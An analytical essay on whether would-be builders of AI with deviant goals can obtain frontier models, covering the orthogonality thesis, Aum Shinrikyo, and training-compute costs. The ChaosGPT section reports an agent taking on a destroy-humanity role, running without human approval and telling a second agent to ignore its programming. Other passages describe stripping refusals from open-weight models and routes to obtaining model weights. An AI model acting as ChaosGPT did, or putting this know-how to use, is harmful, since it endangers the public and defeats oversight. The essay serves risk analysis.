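# Whether people who would build AI with dangerous goals can get frontier capability

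## The question, and the terms needed to follow it

The orthogonality thesis is the claim, in the philosophy of artificial intelligence (AI), that a system's intelligence places almost no limit on the goals it could have. If the thesis is true, a machine might plan and predict better than any human while pursuing a goal that nearly every human would find pointless or monstrous. People who think advanced AI could be dangerous often rely on this claim. Their critics answer that the danger depends on which systems people build, and that hardly anyone wants a monstrous one. But a few people do, and whether they can get systems capable enough to matter depends mostly on money, computer chips, software releases and company security.

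The philosopher Nick Bostrom first stated the thesis formally in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He asks the reader to picture a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, where nearly every point stands for an agent that could logically exist. By intelligence he means, roughly, skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. A final goal is something the agent pursues for its own sake. One of his examples is an AI whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. He allows some exceptions, such as an agent with an urgent wish to be stupid, which would probably not stay intelligent for long.

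Stuart Armstrong thought the thesis was false if taken literally. In *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013), he defended the narrower claim that highly intelligent agents *can exist* with more or less any final goal, as long as the goal is not cripplingly complex and does not refer to the agent's own intelligence. His main argument is that anyone who denies this must believe there is some goal that no efficient real-world algorithm could pursue. They must then also believe that a whole society with huge resources, a million years and every incentive to build such an algorithm would fail. Armstrong finds that extraordinary, and it is hard to disagree with him for any goal as simple as killing people.

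### Possible minds and likely ones

Both versions of the thesis are about what is possible. Bostrom adds in a footnote that a logically possible combination of goal and intelligence may still be hard to produce in practice. Yudkowsky writes in *Orthogonality Thesis*, a reference entry on the AI Alignment Forum, that the claim is about the space of possible designs and leaves open what any researcher would want to build.

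An obvious objection is that people being able to build something is no reason to expect that they will. *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (2024) makes this objection briefly before arguing for danger on other grounds. A commenter under *Orthogonality is expensive*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls the bare orthogonality thesis trivially true, since it requires only that an AI with a given goal be physically possible. Another post on that forum, *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, points out an ambiguity in Armstrong's claim that high intelligence puts "extremely little constraint" on an agent's goals. The claim could mean that few pairings of intelligence and goal are impossible, or that all pairings are about equally likely. His arguments support only the first reading.

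The ambiguity matters because the orthogonality thesis is a premise in a larger argument for existential risk. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, discusses a version with two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and the second is that the orthogonality thesis is true. The argument concludes that superintelligent AI poses an existential risk. Someone can accept both premises and still think the risk is small, because the second establishes only that an AI could have bad goals. Armstrong more or less concedes this. He writes that the first advanced AIs will come from a specific team with specific methods and goals, and that the team's methods will probably focus on a narrow target among all possible goals.

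One reply is that someone may give an AI a bad goal on purpose, which does not require all goals to be equally likely. This reply can draw on Armstrong, who argues that if any human has ever had a goal, people who can build an AI at all could build one with the same goal. His list of human types includes firefighters, religious saints and serial killers, so even AI builders who stay within the range of ordinary human motives could give an AI the goal of murder. Armstrong also says that designers with immoral goals would program their AI not to care about morality and would work hard to stop its goals from drifting, so its intelligence would not correct those goals. Bostrom makes the related point that if the designers are competent, we can predict something of what an AI will do once we know who will build it and what they want from it.

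The counter-reply is that people who would build AI with dangerous goals lack the means. Developing a leading AI system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and the organisations that can afford it have to keep their customers and obey the law. Giving a murderous goal to a weak system produces something like ChaosGPT, an internet stunt from 2023.

Two terms make the dispute easier to state. A *deviant goal* is a final goal that most people would reject, such as mass killing, and that someone deliberately gives to an AI system. A *willing builder* is a person, group or state that would give an AI system such a goal if it could. The reply then rests on three premises:

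1. Willing builders exist.
2. They can get a model at or near the frontier, meaning one of the most capable AI models in existence at the time, or one not far behind.
3. They can make that model pursue the deviant goal, and it is capable enough to do grave harm.

The reply needs all three. If the first is false, capable models could be on every laptop and nobody would use them this way. If the second is false, the willing are stuck with weak systems. The third can fail in two ways, since the goal might not take hold, or it might take hold in a model that cannot do much with it. The premises also have to be true of the same people. A thousand would-be killers without computers and five rich companies without murderous intentions do not add up to one dangerous builder. (A failure here would leave other dangers standing, including AI systems that acquire bad goals by accident.)

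The second and third premises use different standards for capability. "Near the frontier" is relative, so a model can fall far behind without losing any ability. "Capable enough to do grave harm" is closer to an absolute standard. A model's relative position probably matters a lot for hacking, where defenders can use better models than the attacker has. It should matter less for a task whose difficulty doesn't change, such as growing a known pathogen.

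### Who might want to

Pistono and Yampolskiy (2016) present *Unethical Research* as the earliest paper wholly on deliberate malice in AI design. They list eleven kinds of people and organisations that might try to create what they call a malevolent AI. The list includes militaries, governments, corporations, villains, criminals, malicious hackers, doomsday cults, psychopaths who want a place in the history books, and depressed people "looking to commit suicide by AI". It also includes people who ignore caution because they deny that AI is risky, and unethical safety researchers who build something dangerous to justify their funding.

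This is thin evidence for the first premise. Pistono and Yampolskiy list types of actors but give hardly any actual cases, and many of these types do not have a deviant goal in the strict sense. A corporation that wants a monopoly, for example, still wants its customers alive. Pistono and Yampolskiy acknowledge this, and argue that wanting to subjugate some group or gain an advantage is enough to make a malevolent AI attractive to somebody.

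They say even less about resources. They note that each kind of builder would bring its own goals, resources and degree of competence, but they don't elaborate or give a budget for any of the eleven. The only sum they mention is the more than $1 billion pledged to OpenAI, then a new non-profit research company, whose founding they welcomed. Sorting their list by means instead of motive produces an awkward pattern for the reply. The entries with armies or large revenues mostly want power, while those most likely to want everybody dead, the cults and the suicidal, are also the most likely to be poor. A government that wanted extermination would be an exception, and such governments have existed.

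Pistono and Yampolskiy describe two ways people without much money could get a dangerous AI. They warn that distributing AI source code widely might let people without much technical skill turn a safe AI into a malevolent one, though they also think that having more people read the code might fix more problems. They also imagine an "off the shelf" superintelligence that needs only the buyer's own goals added.

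They also stress that there might be many would-be builders, which would raise the chance that at least one succeeds. Suppose *n* willing builders act independently, and each has a chance *p* of getting a frontier model and, if it does, a chance *q* of using it to cause grave harm. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *pq*)ⁿ. With an invented value of 0.001 for *pq*, ten builders give about 1% and a thousand give about 63%. If *p* is zero, the number of builders makes no difference. Independence is the weakest assumption, because a single release of a capable model for download raises *p* for everyone at once.

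### How developers make a model

Pistono and Yampolskiy wrote about source code, but to get hold of one of today's systems, a person needs a file of numbers called the *weights*. The leading models are neural networks, which are layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. The weights are those strengths, and training adjusts them. Whoever holds the weights can run the model and change it. *Compute* is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic.

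The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, describes two main stages of training. In *pre-training*, developers run the network over billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and produces a base model with broad knowledge but no consistent way of behaving. In *post-training*, developers shape the model's behaviour. They show it examples of good answers, and reward it for answers that human raters prefer and for correct solutions to mathematics or programming problems. Most of a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests comes from post-training.

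*Fine-tuning* is further training of a finished model on a small set of examples to change how it behaves. It costs much less than pre-training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a reported cost of about $10,000, excluding pre-training, for one fine-tuning job at DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. Someone who obtains the weights of a good model therefore doesn't have to pay for pre-training, the expensive part.

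Adding a goal is less simple than "off the shelf" suggests. A classical rational agent has a utility function that scores every outcome, and the rest of the system searches for actions that raise the score, so changing the goal means swapping the function. Armstrong points out that many designs, including neural networks, do not have this structure, and no line in a file of weights contains the goal. A willing builder can write the goal into the model's instructions and connect the model to tools such as a web browser, which makes it an *agent*, a system that acts over many steps with little supervision. Or the builder can fine-tune the model until it behaves as though it had the goal. Either method might give a shallow result, so the third premise needs its own evidence.

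*Safeguards* are the measures that keep a model from helping with harm, namely its trained refusals and the provider's filters, monitoring and bans. A *stripped model* is an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may download, from which somebody has removed the trained refusals. Stripping changes which requests the model will answer, but it does not add knowledge the model lacks, such as virology, or give the model a goal of its own. A builder may therefore manage to remove refusals but fail to add capability or give the model a goal, though people often treat the three as one operation.

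### Five ways to a capable model

*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017), drawing on Pistono and Yampolskiy, distinguishes two kinds of abuse: hacking an existing AI system and deliberately creating an unethical one. Developers now make and sell models in ways that give someone willing to build AI with dangerous goals more options than these two.

The builder can train a model from scratch, which gives full control but means paying the full cost of training. Downloading an open-weight model is much cheaper. The developer cannot recall it, and no provider monitors its use on the builder's own machines. But open-weight models have trailed the best *closed* models, whose weights stay with the developer. The *lag* is the time between the day a closed model first reached a score and the day an open-weight model matched it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the lag at under a year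 in late 2025.

Renting access to a closed model avoids the lag. Anyone with a payment card can send requests to many closed models, and some developers also let customers fine-tune them. But the renter never holds the weights, so the provider's filters stay in place and the provider can close the account.

A fourth way is to copy or steal a model. Copying usually means *distillation*, in which one model is trained on the outputs of another and gains some of its ability. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models with as few as 1,000 examples from a stronger one. Distillation needs an existing model to learn from, so it cannot directly advance the frontier, but it can spread existing capabilities, even from closed models. Someone who stole a model's weights would have the whole model, without the provider's filters or monitoring.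 According to the same report, no such theft had been publicly confirmed as of December 2025, but there is research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers.

Finally, a willing builder can work at a frontier developer or own one. An insider with enough access can use the company's compute, weights and post-training tools without paying for them. The obstacles are other people and internal controls, which vary by company. Some developers have committed to protecting their weights against insiders as well as criminal gangs, while others have made no public security commitment.

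## Aum Shinrikyo and ChaosGPT: what willing builders had to work with

Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, is the best-documented group to have combined a wish for mass killing with money and trained scientists. Aum had no AI, but the argument that would-be mass killers lack the means is much older than its application to AI. The cult is a good test of that argument because it appeared to have many of those means.

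Much of what outsiders know about Aum's weapons programmes comes from *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), by Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, who interviewed former leaders of the cult and exchanged letters with them. *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, by Bleek, reviews their findings on biological weapons. Bleek worked on the early stages of their research, so the two accounts aren't independent.

### What the cult had, and what it tried

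Aum grew out of a Tokyo yoga studio in the mid-1980s. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members and some two dozen properties in Japan, as well as offices in the United States, Germany and Russia. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, at first taught that he and his followers could avert a coming apocalypse. Later he taught that only they would survive it, and finally that they should hasten it. Bleek links this last change to the 1990 parliamentary elections, when the cult spent millions of dollars and won very few votes.

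Some of the cult's projects were fantasy. Members went to Serbia to read Nikola Tesla's papers on earthquake machines, and the cult bought land in Australia to prospect for uranium. The biological programme was more serious, though not much more successful. In 1990 members tried to make botulinum toxin, a bacterial poison, by growing bacteria from soil in crude homemade tanks. Danzig and colleagues estimate that the cult produced about 450 metric tons of yellow liquid. It had no effect on mice, and one member reportedly fell into a tank and nearly drowned without becoming ill. The cult still sprayed the liquid, unnoticed, from trucks near two American naval bases, Narita airport, the parliament and the Imperial Palace.

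Two years later the cult turned to anthrax. It obtained a vaccine strain, which does not cause the disease. Two members said afterwards that they had planned to make it lethal by "genetic engineering", which Bleek thinks was almost certainly beyond them. In 1993 the cult sprayed a slurry of it from the roof of one of its buildings in a residential area. Neighbours complained about the smell and the police took samples, but didn't test them until after the subway attack in 1995. Several members inhaled the material by accident and reported no ill effects. Asahara concluded that American officials had talked up bioterrorism to trick groups like his into wasting their time on it.

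*Chemical/Biological Terrorism* describes a sophisticated secret plant where the cult's chemists made sarin and other nerve agents. It also describes a Russian military helicopter and two drones that the cult planned to fit with sprayers. The sarin attacks on the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and the Tokyo subway the following year killed 20 people, according to Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). For Tokyo alone, the Council on Foreign Relations' *Aum Shinrikyo* gives twelve dead and about 6,000 people seeking medical attention, while Zanders's *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists* gives thirteen dead and more than 5,500 injured. Tucker points out in *Toxic Terror* that a conventional bombing would probably have killed more, but Danzig and colleagues judge that the chemical programme was capable of more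 than the subway attack showed.

### Why the biology failed

Danzig explains the difference by saying that growing bacteria takes a "hands-on feel", whereas a trained chemist can follow a recipe. Scholars of weapons programmes call this feel *tacit knowledge*, skill that people pick up by practice and can't fully write down. The head of Aum's biological programme had a degree in agricultural and veterinary medicine and had done doctoral studies in virology, but he was not a microbiologist and had little practice with bacteria.

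Bleek's best guess is that the cult never had a dangerous strain of either organism. He adds that it would probably have failed even with one, because its members would have struggled to grow the strain, would almost certainly have infected or poisoned themselves, and had no good way of spreading the product. In an invented example, a group that must complete four independent steps, with a 30% chance at each, succeeds less than 1% of the time. Removing one step raises that to only about 3%, but doubling the chance at every step raises it to 13%. An AI system that gave moderately useful advice at every step could therefore help such a group more than one that solved a single step completely.

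Aum's history hints that destructive intent and technical competence may tend to exclude each other. In three cases, something that made the group willing to kill also made it worse at killing. The cult would not order bacteria from a legitimate collection because it feared that the police could trace the order. It left the attacks to an inner circle of about a dozen people, whose main qualification was loyalty to Asahara. It also sprayed tons of liquid that it had tested and found useless. Competent scientists would not do this, but people might when they work for a man who believes he can foresee the apocalypse.

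An advocate of the opposite view might reasonably say that little can be concluded from this, since the same cult under the same leader made sarin. Bleek thinks that Aum's bungling mattered about as much as the real difficulty of biological weapons, and that later groups may bungle less. Aum Shinrikyo is also a single, very odd case.

The wider record favours the sceptics. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) reports that after the subway attack several senior public figures predicted a mass-casualty attack with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons within five or ten years, but none came on the scale they feared. *Aum Shinrikyo's efforts to produce biological weapons* calls the cult's biological work an utter failure and argues that people took the wrong lesson from it. Al-Qa'ida put significant resources into chemical, biological and radiological research in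 the 1990s and early 2000s, but has yet to show a serious operational capability.

### A model arrives finished

Aum probably failed to obtain a biological agent that worked, and the comparison with AI does not hold for this step. Bacteria die, mutate and become contaminated, so the cult could spend months growing the wrong thing. Model weights can be copied exactly, so anyone who downloads an open-weight model has the same model its developer tested and can find out whether it works by asking it a question. Running it on a private machine also doesn't produce a smell that neighbours might report, as growing bacteria can.

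The millions of dollars that Aum was willing to spend on unconventional weapons would not train a leading AI system from scratch, but they would pay for a great deal of fine-tuning. A modern Aum would have no reason to repeat the initial training that a developer had already done.

A group that obtained a model would still have to carry out its plan. To use a pathogen, it would need tanks and sprayers, as Aum did, and practice. The group could use a model to find out why a culture had died, and Aum badly needed someone who could explain that, but Danzig's remark about a hands-on feel suggests that written advice has limits. A cyberattack would have no such physical stage. Aum is therefore a better guide to some uses of AI than to others, and a poor guide to how hard it is to obtain AI.

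### The apocalyptic residual

How much this matters depends partly on how many people share Aum's aims. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom calls such people the "apocalyptic residual", which he defines as the actors who would act in ways that destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them. He expects them to exist because humans vary so much that, for almost any act, however immoral or self-defeating, somebody will choose it.

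The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. An atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make, but Bostrom imagines that anyone could set one off with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. Szilard might keep the secret for a while, but other physicists would find it, and then a few people would start destroying cities. Bostrom calls this a Type-1 vulnerability, meaning a technology so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual makes the devastation of civilisation extremely likely. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output lasting over a decade.

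Bostrom's definition of a Type-1 vulnerability assumes what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition, which is roughly the world as it is. States can't reliably stop every small group from breaking the law, no reliable mechanism solves global coordination problems, and people's motives vary widely. He also notes that a technology can be harder to use and still count as a Type-1 vulnerability if a single incident does more damage. He doesn't claim to know that such a technology is coming, but he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that none is.

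The philosopher Émile Torres argues that scholars have paid too much attention to weapons and too little to their users. *Who would destroy the world?* (2016), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, compares two imaginary worlds. In one, nearly every citizen has access to many weapons that could end civilisation. In the other, there is only one such weapon, and a quarter of the population can use it. Which world is safer depends on who lives in each. The second has fewer weapons and fewer people who can use them, but the first is safer if everyone in it is peaceful and a few of the people with access in the second are fanatics.

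*Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists* (Torres, 2023) gives historical examples of several kinds of such people ("omnicidal" means wanting to kill everyone). Torres also discusses a rival approach from the researcher Luke Kemp, which focuses on "Agents of Doom", the powerful bodies that would bear most responsibility for a catastrophe. Torres concludes that the two approaches should be used together.

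The usual objection is that people who would kill everyone are extremely rare and mostly incompetent. Lists of such people do tend to include poor examples. *The map of agents which may create x-risks* lists the Islamic State and the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement as examples of those willing to end the world who lack the technology. Neither is a good example of a group that would kill everyone given the chance, because the Islamic State wanted to rule people and the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement asks its supporters not to have children. There doesn't seem to be a serious estimate of how many people would kill everyone if they could.

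Even so, rarity supports the objection less than it appears to. Suppose one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, which makes 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. If only one in a thousand of those is competent enough to use a given technology, eight remain. If the technology gets easier, so that one in ten can use it, there are 800, even though the residual is no larger. (These numbers are invented, and "competent enough" is a big simplification.) The objection depends on the required competence staying high. It has stayed high for nuclear weapons. Only nine states have them, and no non-state group is believed ever to have had one. Whether it will for AI depends on how much of the competence comes with the model.

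One could also try to shrink the residual. Ćirković, an astronomer who replied to Bostrom's paper, proposes deradicalisation programmes for this. If they worked, they would help with any technology, but they would have to work very well, since a handful of people might be enough.

### ChaosGPT

In April 2023 an anonymous user posted a YouTube video of an AI agent they had instructed to destroy humanity. This is the standard example of an incompetent attempt to give AI a deviant goal, although it was probably a joke and its maker was probably not a willing builder.

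ChaosGPT was a modified version of Auto-GPT, a free program that turned a language model into an agent. According to The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI*, the user gave it a name, a character ("destructive, power-hungry, manipulative AI") and a list of goals. Auto-GPT then repeatedly prompted the model for thoughts, reasoning, a plan and a criticism of the plan, carried out the next action, and passed the result back to the model. It could search the web, read and write files, run code, and start other AI agents to help. A person would normally approve each step, but the user switched on "continuous mode", which removes that requirement. The Quint's *There's an AI Bot Named ChaosGPT* reports that the program first displayed a warning that it might run forever or do things the user would not usually authorise.

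ChaosGPT had five goals: destroy humanity, establish global dominance, cause chaos and destruction, control people by manipulating them, and become immortal. Each came with a short explanation. According to IFLScience's *An AI Program Is Currently Trying To Destroy Humanity*, the explanation for causing chaos was that the AI took pleasure in it.

ChaosGPT first searched Google for the most destructive weapons. It found the Tsar Bomba, a Soviet hydrogen bomb tested in 1961, and posted about it on Twitter to attract followers. It then started a second agent to research weapons. That agent replied that it was focused on peace, and it still refused when ChaosGPT told it to ignore its programming. ChaosGPT went back to Google. By the time Vice published *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to 'Destroy Humanity'* (2023), the results were two tweets from an account with 19 followers.

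BGR's *AI Bot Tweets Out Plan To 'Eliminate' Humanity* partly credits the protections in OpenAI's models for ChaosGPT's failure. Those protections stopped the second agent but not the main one, which took on its role readily and produced pages of plans. The main agent failed because its plans were no good. It could find a web page about a hydrogen bomb but had no way to obtain one, and it could not come up with a smaller step that would have helped.

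Sources disagree on which model ChaosGPT used. The Decoder says GPT-3.5, through OpenAI's paid service, while Futurism connects it with an attempt "to make GPT-4 fully autonomous". A forum post titled *ChaosGPT* notes that Auto-GPT could run on either, which may explain the confusion. Either way, an anonymous person with a payment card had rented a model at or near the frontier, since GPT-4 was the frontier in April 2023 and GPT-3.5 was the generation before. The second premise of the reply, that willing builders can get such a model, was therefore more or less true of ChaosGPT, although frontier models at the time were not very capable in absolute terms.

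ChaosGPT's failure reflects the limits of AI agents in 2023, and agents have improved greatly since then. In July 2026, the British and American government institutes that test AI published results for a simulated cyberattack with 32 steps. The most capable American models reached step 28.5 on average. Anyone who repeated the ChaosGPT stunt with one of these models would face stronger obstacles from the provider, but the agent would not necessarily get stuck at the search stage as ChaosGPT did.

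### Telling a model its goal, and training one in

ChaosGPT's goals came only from instructions that Auto-GPT put in the model's prompt. If the user had deleted them, the same model would have gone back to tasks like writing business plans. The instructions left its trained habits intact. The Decoder describes how the agent chose manipulating people as its route to power but planned to do so within the law, which is inconsistent with seriously pursuing its goal of exterminating humanity.

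In 2022, Yannic Kilcher, who makes videos about machine learning, built GPT-4chan by fine-tuning an open-weight model, GPT-J, on years of posts from the politics board of 4chan, an anonymous forum where racist abuse is routine. He then let it post there, and it wrote thousands of messages. It was offensive without being instructed to be, because the training had changed its weights, so anyone who copied the weights had an offensive model too.

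GPT-4chan did not have a deviant goal either. Kilcher had trained it to write like a 4chan user, and it predicted what such a user would say next without planning or tracking whether its posts had any effect. A willing builder would need a goal, a loop for acting on it, and a disposition to match. ChaosGPT had a stated goal and the loop, while GPT-4chan had only the disposition.

A willing builder can give a model a dangerous goal through instructions or training. Writing an instruction takes almost no work, but the model may refuse it or drift back to its usual behaviour over a long task. Training takes more work and should give a more durable result, but the result is harder to check, because a model that has only learned to talk like a murderer will pass many of the same tests as one that would plan a murder. A builder can also combine the methods by first removing a model's refusals and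 then stating the goal in plain words, which may be enough for most purposes.

### What terrorists have done with AI so far

By July 2026 Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that tracks extremists' use of technology, had recorded more than 30 cases in which people used AI as an operational assistant in a real plot or attack. The cases involved at least 11 different AI tools and were linked to more than 70 deaths. AI may not have caused all of these deaths, since some of the attackers would presumably have killed the same people without it. But the count probably misses recent cases, because it depends largely on arrests and prosecutions, which come months or years after the events.

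In these cases, people with violent plans asked AI for help, which is different from giving an AI system a deviant goal of its own. Most terrorists don't have a deviant goal in the strict sense, since they want a state, a revolution or revenge on a particular enemy. But the figures show that some people who intend to kill already use these systems.

Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin (2026), in *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?*, doubt that this matters much. They argue that terrorists look for tools that are cheap, simple, reliable and easy to adapt, and seldom experiment at the frontiers of knowledge. Their example is the Memopark, a Swiss pocket parking timer that the Provisional IRA used in bombs. On their reading of the evidence, AI makes propaganda and research on targets more efficient but has not given terrorists new abilities, and chemical or biological weapons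 still require a great deal of skill. They also note that President Obama warned of terrorist cyberattacks in 2009, and that nobody can yet confidently attribute a destructive cyberattack to a terrorist organisation.

Other analysts reach similar conclusions. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* predicts that terrorists will rely on commercial and open-source tools, with "cumulative rather than revolutionary" effects. Broekaert and Clarke, in *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, find that AI makes the worst scenarios more severe but the more likely ones only moderately worse, though they add that small gains in efficiency can compound.

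If terrorists adopt whatever is cheap and easy, as sceptics argue from the example of the parking timer, we should expect them to adopt stripped models. These are free, take instructions in plain English and work for almost any task, with no provider watching. The largest models need more hardware than a household has, but someone could run one as a service for others.

Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin accept that AI tools are already widely available to terrorists, so the disagreement is about how much such a model can help someone with little skill. Their view is well supported for the past, but their evidence comes mostly from a period when the AI that terrorists could easily get was not capable of much. As with ChaosGPT, that makes the evidence a weak guide to what happens when an ordinary, freely available model is good at the difficult parts.

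## Grok 4 and Kimi K2.5: who can pay for a training run

The cost of training a model from scratch depends heavily on how good the model has to be. In July 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4, whose final training run probably cost several hundred million dollars. Less than seven months later the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, which does about as well across a wide range of tests. Its final run probably cost between $7 million and $33 million. Far more people could raise that much than could raise several hundred million, but the estimate excludes most of what a builder would have to pay for.

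### Who has the computers

A handful of companies do most frontier training. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the chips and money behind AI, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) how much compute five leading developers were using at the end of 2025, measured in equivalents of the H100, an NVIDIA chip widely used for training. OpenAI had about 1.7 million, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta Superintelligence Labs 1.0 million, and SpaceXAI, as xAI is now called, 0.6 million. Epoch AI doesn't know how Google divides its chips between DeepMind and the rest of the company, so DeepMind's figure could be anywhere from 1.0 to 2.5 million, and the order is uncertain. The totals also include chips used to serve customers, which made up about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025.

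Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, and that Google alone holds about a quarter, or roughly 5 million H100-equivalents. That implies a world total of about 20 million, of which the five developers together used a little under a third. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the compute they use and rent most of it from cloud companies. Someone willing to build AI with dangerous goals could in principle rent compute too, if they had enough money.

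The best figures for countries and universities are older. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers about 500 publicly documented machines that had at least 1% of the leading machine's performance when they started up. In March 2025 companies owned about 80% of the total performance, up from less than 40% in 2019, while the share owned by governments and universities had fallen from about 60% to about 15%. The United States hosted about 75% of the total and China about 15%. The largest machine, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 chips and about $7 billion of hardware, and needed as much power as 250,000 American households. The largest public machine, El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, had 22% of Colossus's performance.

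Pilz and colleagues estimate that their data cover only 10–20% of the world's capacity. They probably missed more company machines than government ones, because governments publish more. The true government share may therefore be even lower, though a secret government machine would raise it.

Spending has grown a lot since then. A typical one-gigawatt AI data centre, which has about three times the power Colossus had in March 2025, costs $38 billion up front, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026. In April, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put the year's capital spending by the largest cloud companies at nearly $700 billion, and by June Epoch AI expected the spending of the five largest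 to exceed their operating cash flow within months. No cult or terrorist group can spend this much. The few individuals who could are likely to do it as Musk did, by owning an AI company.

### The same score on a fraction of the compute

A willing builder might settle for a model somewhat behind the leaders. We can make a rough estimate of the savings from a table published by Epoch AI. It lists models with their estimated training compute and their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests) into a single number. The original March 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 126, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scored 150.

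| Model | Released | ECI | Training compute (FLOP) | Chip-hours | Cost | Chips for a 90-day run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 147.4 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 347 million | $694 million | 161,000 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 46 million | $92 million | 21,000 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.2 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 4 million | $8 million | 1,900 |

The last three columns are calculated on the assumption that each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second, about 40% of an H100's theoretical peak, and rents for $2 an hour. At that rate, one chip does 1.44 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in an hour, so Kimi K2.5's 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP would take about 4 million chip-hours and cost about $8 million. By these figures, Moonshot matched Grok 4's score six and a half months later with about 1/86 of the compute.

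Epoch AI marks the Grok 4 figure as speculative. In a separate calculation, it estimates that the run took 246 million chip-hours and cost $490 million, which implies that xAI got about 40% more work out of each chip than the table assumes. It also warns that its inputs come largely from xAI's public statements, which are often vague. Still, the run would have to be much smaller than either estimate to come close to Kimi K2.5's.

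Epoch AI is more confident in its estimate for Kimi K2.5, which can be roughly reproduced. The model has 1.04 trillion weights, according to *Kimi K2.5*, a technical reference page. But Moonshot divided much of the network into 384 "experts", and only eight of these, plus one that is always on, process any given token (a small piece of text or image), so each token uses only about 32 billion weights. According to NVIDIA, Moonshot made Kimi K2.5 by training an earlier model, Kimi K2, on about 15 trillion more tokens. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six FLOP per active weight per token, so the extra training took about 6 × 32 billion × 15 trillion, or 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Training Kimi K2 had already taken 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which brings the total to 5.9 × 10²⁴, very close to Epoch AI's estimate.

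The comparison with GPT-5 is less dramatic. OpenAI used about 11 times as much compute as Moonshot and got a score 1.8 points higher. The difference in scores is small, since their plausible ranges, 146–158 and 145–155, mostly overlap. The compute estimate for GPT-5 is also speculative, and estimates for closed models can be very imprecise. Anthropic said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and from that Epoch AI could only narrow its compute to between 1.1 × 10²⁵ and 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the GPT-5 estimate is off by a factor of three in either direction, Kimi K2.5 used between a quarter and a thirty-fourth of GPT-5's compute.

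Most of the 86-fold difference already existed in July 2025, so it doesn't measure six months of technical progress. Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3-235B came out 16 days after Grok 4 and scored 145.8 on 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4 and scored higher than it on less than a seventh of the compute. Either xAI used its compute inefficiently, or the estimate for Grok 4 is too high. The scores may also overstate how capable the open-weight models are, because, as Epoch AI cautions, such models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than closed ones. The comparison does support the weaker claim that by early 2026 a developer could get within a few points of the previous summer's best models with a run costing millions of dollars, which is all a willing builder needs.

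### What $8 million leaves out

The price could easily be too low. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use more cautious assumptions for Chinese developers. They assume that developers use H800s, which have the same peak speed as H100s but slower memory and connections, and get 15–35% of that speed in pre-training. They assume a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. Applying these ranges to Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot trained on H800s, gives $7 million to $33 million. Reinforcement learning, the reward-based part of post-training, uses chips even less efficiently, so the true figure could be higher.

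A larger omission is the work before the final run, when developers try out ideas on small models, generate training data, and train models they never release. Denain and Wu found that final runs accounted for 9.6% of total spending on research and development compute at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. Z.ai and MiniMax are Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. If Moonshot's share was in the same range, an $8 million run implies $36 million to $84 million of compute in total, or as much as $340 million on the least favourable assumptions about price. For comparison, MiniMax spent $141 million on research compute in a year and Z.ai spent $216 million.

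The price of a final training run can be far below the cost of developing the model. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, but developing GPT-5 probably took more compute in total. The table's $92 million for GPT-5's final run leaves out nearly all the research OpenAI had to do first. It is about 1% of OpenAI's projected spending on research compute for 2025, which was about $9 billion.

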